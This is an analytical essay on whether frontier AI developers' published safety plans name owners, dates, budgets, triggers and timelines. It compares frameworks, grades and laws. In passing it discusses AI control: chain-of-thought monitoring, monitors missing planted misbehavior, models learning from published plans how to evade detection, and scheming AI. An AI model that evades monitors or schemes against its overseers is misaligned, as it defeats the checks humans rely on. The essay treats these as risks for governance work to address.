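The Future of Life Institute's indicator for strategy covers concreteness. The Institute looks for specific, detailed plans with clear criteria for halting, and lists governance, resources and step-by-step implementation among the signs of a good plan. But it also thinks companies should have plans that are "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems" very soon. This tests whether a plan would work, and a precise and honest plan could fail because nobody yet knows how to align superintelligent AI.

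One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate." More detail about owners and dates would not have answered this objection.

The strategy indicator is also one of four that make up the grade for existential safety. The others cover monitoring inside the company, published safety research and support for outside researchers. Reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute averages their grades. According to the report, the three leaders scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

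| Company | Existential safety, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 | Safety research publications since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | B- | 46 |
| OpenAI | D+ | C+ | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | D | C | 40 |
| Meta | F | C- | 9 |
| xAI | F | D | 0 |

The grade for the safety framework is closer to a grade for concreteness, because companies earn higher marks for defined thresholds, oversight and documentation. All five companies do better on it than on existential safety. The framework grade also depends on judgments about how well a company covers the risks, so even Anthropic's B- doesn't mean that an outsider could check most of its commitments.

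### The highest grade was D+

The Future of Life Institute's materials are unclear about the top grade for existential safety. The web edition and the two-page summary both state that no company exceeds C-, which suggests that at least one received it, but the summary's table shows nothing above D+.

The full report confirms the table's grade. It gives Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety in both overall tables and in the detailed results. The sentence about C- is true, since D+ is lower, but it makes the results sound better than they were. The report's text also overstates OpenAI's overall grade, giving C+ where the table has C. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.

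The Independent reported that the highest grade in December 2025 was a D. The rise to D+ is weak evidence of progress, because the panel gained a member between the two editions and each grade is an average of personal judgments. The reviewers were also unhappy that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments to pause.

### The documents against the five criteria

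In the table below, "met" means that the text is specific enough for an outsider with access to check. "Partly" means that it covers the criterion but leaves out something important, such as the amount of a budget. A safeguard due before a release but without a calendar date counts as "partly" on the second criterion. "Absent" means only that the published document lacks the details, which the company may have internally or in another document. For example, the owner and resources for Anthropic's roadmap are covered in the company's main policy.

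| Document | Who acts | By when | With what resources | What changes with the evidence | How much time it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) | Absent: no owners for the work | Absent: no schedule | Absent: no budget | Partly: stronger safeguards if testers cause harm | Partly: powerful AI plausible by 2030 |
| OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) | Absent: principles only | Absent: no deadlines | Absent: no budget | Absent: no triggers | Absent: "continuous" progress, with no dates |
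| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Met: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Partly: safeguards due before release | Partly: 5–10% of staff on security and related work | Partly: next tier of safeguards undefined | Absent: forecasts only to the next round of tests |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Partly: one or more of three councils | Partly: safety case due before general release | Absent: no budget | Partly: "may" pause | Absent: no forecast |
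| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026) | Absent: an unnamed "governance function" | Partly: safeguards due before release | Absent: no budget | Partly: limits on release, but no commitment to pause | Absent: no forecast |
| Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April 2026) | Met: Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | Partly: safeguards due before release | Partly: "sufficient," with no amount | Partly: two standards for continuing development | Absent: notes only that experts disagree |
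| xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Absent: no defined decision-maker | Partly: limits apply to deployment | Absent: no budget | Partly: numerical limits, but no clear response | Absent: no forecast |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Met: advisory group recommends, chief executive or designee decides | Partly: safeguards due before release | Partly: a duty to provide them, with no amount | Partly: a halt at Critical, with unclear scope | Absent: no date for reaching a threshold |
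| Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) | Partly: one officer for the whole policy | Met: dated goals and a public log | Partly: "sufficient," with no minimum | Partly: a new goal or an explanation in some cases | Met: automated research plausible from early 2027 |

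## Is it reasonable to ask this of developers?

The critics' case rests on an argument that none of them wrote out in full. It has three premises:

1. A company that expects to build AGI soon, and so exposes everyone to the risk, owes people a plan for dealing with it.
2. Nobody can properly check or improve a plan that leaves out who acts, by when, with what resources, what changes with the evidence and how much time it assumes.
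3. Developers can supply these details at a cost they can bear.

If all three are true, developers ought to have concrete plans and show them to somebody who can check them. It doesn't follow that they have to publish every detail.

### Who owes a plan, and for what

Hobbhahn defends the first premise on moral grounds in *What's the short timeline plan?*. He thinks that if a company is building something that will affect nearly everyone, nearly everyone should be able to understand why they should or shouldn't expect it to be safe. People already accept this for older dangers. A firm that stores explosives beside a town, for example, owes its neighbors an emergency plan even if it believes an explosion is unlikely.

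The premise requires only that a catastrophe be plausible enough to justify a lot of work, so it holds even for a developer that doesn't expect one. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is roughly in this position. In an interview that Wiblin recorded in December 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, Shah said he had found no compelling argument that AI will end up dangerously misaligned by default, but he considers it plausible enough to justify that work.

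Shah puts a sensible limit on the duty. His team usually plans between three months and five years ahead, and he thinks it would be hubris to claim to have identified every problem that superintelligence will bring. But five years from the interview is the end of 2030, and Google considers powerful AI plausible by then. The company's planning period therefore already covers the possible arrival of AGI, even if it doesn't cover much of what comes afterward.

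The duty belongs to the company as a whole. Shah's team only advises, and Google's chief executive could overrule its recommendation. Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices, liked Google's research agenda but thought safety there depended less on better plans from the safety team than on leaders' willingness to do "moderately costly things." Critics have good reason to ask about resources, because only a company's leaders can promise to fund what its safety team proposes.

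### Judging companies by what they do now

Shah disagrees with the second premise. He would rather judge companies by whether they are doing the right things now than by what they have promised to do later. He wants outside auditors with enough expertise and access to look into the details, and he agreed when Wiblin compared them to the central bank staff who constantly monitor commercial banks. Such an auditor could notice a badly designed test even if the company had followed every written rule.

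Auditors would still need to know what the company intends. Suppose they find that nobody has started isolating the research network. They can't tell whether this is a problem unless they know when the company expects to need the isolated network and how long the work will take. Bank supervisors rely on plans as well as monitoring. Since the 2008 financial crisis, American law has required the largest banks to file plans for their own orderly failure. Regulators publish part of each plan and keep the rest confidential.

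The premise is worded a little too strongly, because a plan that lacks one detail can still be partly checked. Anyone can see whether a company met a deadline, even without knowing its budget. But each missing detail rules out one kind of check, and an auditor can't recover the detail by examining the plan more closely.

### Planning when the future is uncertain

Joshua Clymer wrote a playbook for an imaginary developer, yet he cited Eisenhower's view that plans matter much less than planning. A company may learn a great deal by thinking through what could happen, but it would be foolish to expect events to follow the resulting document, and perhaps unfair to hold the company to its details.

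Shah gave an example of how quickly advice can change. Two or three years before the interview, many people working on safety wanted developers to train models on more writing about alignment, so that the models could help more with alignment research. By late 2025, opinion had nearly reversed, because a model trained on such writing might learn to play the part of a malicious AI, or learn in detail about the safeguards it would have to evade. A company that had promised to add this material would have had to break its promise or do something it now thought unsafe.

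He is skeptical of advance rules in general because they are written before the evidence is available and can't adjust to what people learn later. In his view, either clever people under pressure will find a way around such a rule, or it will be strict enough to place a huge burden on the company.

These are strong reasons not to promise to use a particular method forever, but they are weaker objections to a plan that states the intended result, leaves the method open and sets a date for reconsidering both. A concrete plan also doesn't have to be binding. Anthropic publicly retired its alignment goal and explained why, which is more informative than never having had one. Much of Shah's objection is to binding promises. When Wiblin asked what Google was "committing" to do, Shah was wary of the word and preferred "planning to do." He also thinks it matters that companies plan for future problems,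 and he is happy for people to judge them on that.

A conditional branch is a way to plan under uncertainty, and Shah described most of one. His median guess was that people would be able to monitor models by reading their chains of thought for about four or five more years. Google was already considering what to do after that, and he expected it to rely on broader control measures. To complete the branch, Google would need to add a trigger, such as the share of planted misbehavior that its monitors miss, and say who measures it. With that trigger, the branch would work even if his guess about the date were badly wrong.

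Some events will not fit any branch of a plan. Google mainly plans for AI's abilities to keep rising smoothly. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Mowshowitz accepts this as the main case but wants at least a rough plan for a sudden jump. He describes the existing plan as pushing "the big red alarm button," and notes that someone must still decide who may push it and what happens next. He wants companies to settle these questions beforehand because there would be little time and a lot of pressure not to push it.

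Asking developers for a concrete safety plan is a modest request, and uncertainty makes it more reasonable. A company that can't list every possible emergency can still name the person with the authority to stop work in an unforeseen one.

### What publication gives away

A detailed plan may help the wrong readers. If a company announces when it will finish isolating its network, thieves learn how long they have. Its budget and forecasts could help rivals decide where to invest. Shah's worry about training data also applies, since a future model might learn from a published plan how its developer intends to catch it.

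Some safety work is also too unfinished to publish. When Google released its Gemini 3 Pro model, it relied partly on a cybersecurity test whose numerical results it left out of the safety report. Shah said that the test was good enough to rule out the dangerous level of ability but was still changing, and that Google would have to explain every change if it published the details. Wiblin replied that a cynic might find it convenient that Google could clear the model with a test that wasn't good enough to show to anyone.

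The public probably doesn't need to see a half-finished test, but somebody outside the company should see it before the company relies on it. Hobbhahn proposes giving outside experts the full plan under confidentiality agreements and the public a version without secrets, which would deal with most such cases. For example, a developer could publish a commitment to isolate its network before its models automate research, and give the date only to an outside auditor.

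One weakness of confidential checks is that the company decides what to hide. Williams and Freund describe a partial remedy in Anthropic's February 2026 policy. An outside reviewer would judge whether the company's redactions materially changed a risk report's conclusions, but only if the redactions were significant and the model was above a very high level of ability. A simpler safeguard would be to let the auditor announce whether the company met each confidential deadline, because the auditor's access does little for anyone else without some right to report the result.

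Secrecy is a weak reason for omitting some details entirely. For example, a thief would probably not benefit from learning that the head of security is responsible for monitoring.

### Promises a company makes alone

A company that keeps a burdensome promise may fall behind a competitor that made none. This was Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Until then, the company had said it would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. The new version dropped this commitment and introduced the roadmap of non-binding goals.

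Williams and Freund report a second reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also defended it by pointing out how much effort the existing protections had taken. He argued that security at the top of RAND's scale isn't currently possible.

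Anthropic had roughly three options, according to Williams and Freund. It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, at the risk of falling behind.

Anthropic could have left the promise in place and later used an escape clause. The policy's first version limited this clause to an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Relying on the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little danger, even when they added a lot.

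The remaining option was to drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. Williams and Freund concluded that this was the best of the three, although their first reaction to the new policy had been rather negative. They would rather have a company be honest about its constraints than leave a commitment in its policy that it won't follow. They also noted that Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards and promised to make a serious effort to match any rival's more effective ones if the cost was comparable.

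This is a persuasive defense of giving up a promise that the company would have broken, but a less persuasive answer to the incentive problem. If a company avoids declaring that it has crossed a threshold because the consequences are burdensome, someone else could do the measuring. Anthropic also still has a reason to play down a model's added danger, because it can go ahead on the grounds that the added danger is small if its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve.

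The rewrite also changed Anthropic's default when it is unsure what rivals are doing. Both versions made the stronger safeguards depend on other developers. Under the old one, Anthropic started from a high standard and could lower it if rivals didn't have similar protections. Now it starts from a lower standard and raises it if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Since developers can rarely verify one another's safeguards, the new default makes Anthropic more likely to carry on in cases where the old one favored caution.

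Williams and Freund also doubted that a report calling the risk unacceptable would have the same effect as a real pause if Anthropic went ahead anyway. A pause would have shown that the company took the risk seriously, and it might have prompted others to act. They were less troubled than some critics because they had never thought a pause was likely. But many people had believed the promise was firm, Anthropic had not corrected them, and some of them now trust its other commitments less. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also objected to the weakening of pause commitments.

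Another concern was that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse. The timing of their changes is only weak evidence for this. Google DeepMind dropped its commitment to pause in September 2025, five months before Anthropic did. Meta removed its "Stop" label two months after Anthropic's change, which fits the concern but doesn't show that Meta was following Anthropic's example.

Most of what the critics ask for wouldn't make a company fall behind its rivals. A rival gains nothing if Anthropic names the owner of a safeguard or publishes a date for a report. The exceptions are long pauses, security that slows research, and very large safety budgets. Williams and Freund also suggested requiring the board's approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability, which Anthropic could have done easily and on its own.

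A company can make a concrete promise about the expensive items even if that promise depends on its rivals. For example, it could commit to pausing for three months if four named companies do the same and a named body confirms it. Shah generally prefers industry standards to measures that one company takes alone. When Wiblin suggested that Google limit how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do internally without writing any of it down, Shah replied that this was feasible but would be more stable as an industry-wide standard.

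If the problem is that acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic's own logic implies that it should push hard for regulation. In March 2026, Williams and Freund thought its efforts fell short. In November, Amodei went considerably further, proposing a compulsory waiting period and government power to block risky training.

### What the details cost, and whether they reward the right work

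Safety changes are harder to schedule than outsiders may think. Shah explained that a single set of weights in a model like Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, including safety, speed, languages and following instructions. A change that improves one can unexpectedly damage another, so the company can make only a few safety changes at once, and they take a long time. Filters that sit outside the model are easier to update.

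A developer could reasonably give firm dates for the filters and wider date ranges for changes to the model itself. A plan is also more valuable if a company can make only a few changes this year, because their order matters a lot and outsiders can't question it without seeing it.

Shah's sharper complaint is that some requests only make a company show that it cares. He imagined a company announcing that it had spent 1,000 hours examining a model, after hiring contractors for much of the work and ignoring what they said. The figure would be concrete and an auditor could confirm it, but the model would be no safer. He worries that rewarding such figures makes companies focus on looking good and makes it harder for their staff to speak frankly about what works.

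Deadlines can have a similar effect. Companies want to release new models as soon as they can, so a rule requiring tests before every release encourages staff to make the tests quick. Shah would rather test at intervals and act well before a model reaches the dangerous level. He makes an exception for a model's tendency to misbehave, because small changes in training can alter it greatly between versions.

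Box-ticking is a serious risk, as xAI's limit on dishonesty showed, but some criteria are more vulnerable to it than others. Figures for staff, hours and compute are the easiest to inflate because they measure effort. They are best used as an early warning that a project is short of people, and developers should get no credit for higher figures. A target for results is harder to game if an independent auditor designs and runs the test. A company may still aim for whatever the test measures, so the auditor should be free to change it.

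Long documents also take up time that their writers could spend on safety work. Shah has asked policy specialists what they use Google's safety reports for. Some said they valued the details of the evaluations, but most of those had never heard of the research papers in which Google explains the evaluations more fully. This is a good argument for a short public plan. A two-page table of owners, dates and triggers would take far less work to write than Google's research agenda and would be easier for outsiders to check.

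### How much a plan has to contain

Shah also commented on Hobbhahn's post in January 2025. He broadly liked the plan but told Hobbhahn that the post was too gloomy about what would happen if developers missed any part of it. Hobbhahn had called a layer of measures absolutely required, including a second line of defense. Shah gave the example of a developer that kept its model's reasoning readable and honest and monitored it closely, but had no other controls. Taken literally, Hobbhahn's post implied that this developer was probably heading for catastrophe, whereas Shah thought its measures would very likely stop the first AI that speeds up alignment research from scheming successfully.

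The same caution applies to the five criteria. A company that leaves out its safety budget isn't necessarily reckless, and a company could handle AGI well with a vague plan, good judgment and some luck. But as Shah himself wrote, a measure can be worth taking because it reduces risk, even if it isn't necessary. Critics can ask for all five details without claiming that leaving one out would lead to disaster.

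In a separate exchange about Google's research agenda, Shah objected to how people in AI safety use the word "plan." Outside the field, he wrote, nobody expects a plan to include an estimate of its chance of failure. He doubted that the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, contained many pages on what to do if the United Nations became deadlocked.

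The commenter he was answering checked and agreed that it hadn't. But in 1946 anyone could guess that the nuclear arms race would resume if the proposal failed. It is much harder to guess what Google would do if its methods for using AI to check other AI didn't work. It seems fair to ask a plan to spell out its fallback only when readers couldn't guess it. None of the five criteria requires developers to estimate their probability of success, an estimate that Shah considers unusual.

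### The part that belongs to governments

Akash, the commenter who pointed out that Hobbhahn's plan leaves out work on governments, thought governments could suddenly become much more concerned about AI. ChatGPT had increased Washington's interest in AI more than many people expected, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 had quickly led to sweeping new security laws. Akash thought somebody should have proposals ready for such a moment, including designs for an international research project and ways to verify that countries are keeping an agreement. Hobbhahn welcomed the idea of a companion plan in which governments do most of the work.

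Another reader asked what a careful company would achieve if somebody else could build an unsafe model soon afterward. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 about nine weeks after o1 came out, probably without stealing o1's weights. On that evidence, even a company that solved alignment would have only about two months before others could build an equally capable model without its safeguards.

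These comments show that a developer's plan can't be sufficient on its own, but they don't excuse a developer from having one. Shah said that if Google found itself unprepared for the next stage of AI, it might slow down, pause, talk to governments or try to persuade others to act. Google could make this concrete in its plan by stating what evidence would lead it to warn a government, which agency it would call and how soon.

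### What the law already requires

Part of what the critics ask for is already law in California. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Williams and Freund note that it also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk.

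The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. New York's law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

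California's law and the European code cover the five criteria very unevenly.

| Criterion | California's law | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A description of internal governance, but no named owner for each safeguard | Documented responsibility for each risk, at every level of the company |
| By when | Deadlines for reports, but not for building safeguards | Points for testing, but no date for finished safeguards |
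| With what resources | No figure | "Appropriate" resources |
| What changes with the evidence | Thresholds and safeguards that the developer chooses | Safeguards for each level of risk |
| How much time it assumes | No forecast | An estimate of when the next level of risk will arrive |

The duty to follow a published framework gives a company's promises some legal force, but it may also discourage precise promises. A developer that promises to catch 95% of attacks with its monitors could break the law if the monitors catch 94%, while one that promises only to "improve monitoring" could hardly break it. Regulators can correct this incentive only if they can also object to a framework for being too vague.

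OpenAI's response to these laws, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, is broader than the company's Preparedness Framework in one respect, since its main risks include harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI also lists model reporting, security, incident response, outside expertise and updates among its subjects. The list doesn't include a safety budget or a schedule for building safeguards, and California's law requires neither.

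OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements." Anthropic has likewise published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Separating legal compliance from voluntary commitments makes it clearer what the law demands. It may also let a company weaken its most ambitious commitments without breaking the law, because they are in the voluntary document.

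### In public, in confidence or together with rivals

The objections affect the criteria differently, so it makes sense to ask for each detail where a developer can reasonably give it.

| Criterion | Reasonable to ask in public | Reasonable to ask in confidence | Reasonable only jointly with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The post that owns each main safeguard, and who can stop work | Names and staffing of sensitive security teams | Nothing |
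| By when | Dates for tests, reports and most safeguards | Dates that would reveal an open weakness to attackers | Dates for safeguards that would greatly slow the company's research |
| With what resources | A minimum for major safety projects, and what it covers | Full figures for staff and compute | A budget large enough to cost the company its lead |
| What changes with the evidence | The trigger, the first response and who decides | Details of tests that people or models could learn to evade | Long pauses and the most expensive security |
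| How much time it assumes | A range for when important capabilities could arrive | The company's estimate of its lead, and how long sensitive safeguards will take | Nothing |

A developer can do most of this alone, including everything in the first two columns. Developers have the best excuse for not acting alone in the last column, where a promise would hurt them most. Even there, a company can publish the pause agreement it would accept, including which rivals would have to join, how long the pause would last and who would verify it. Other companies and governments would then have a specific offer to accept or reject.
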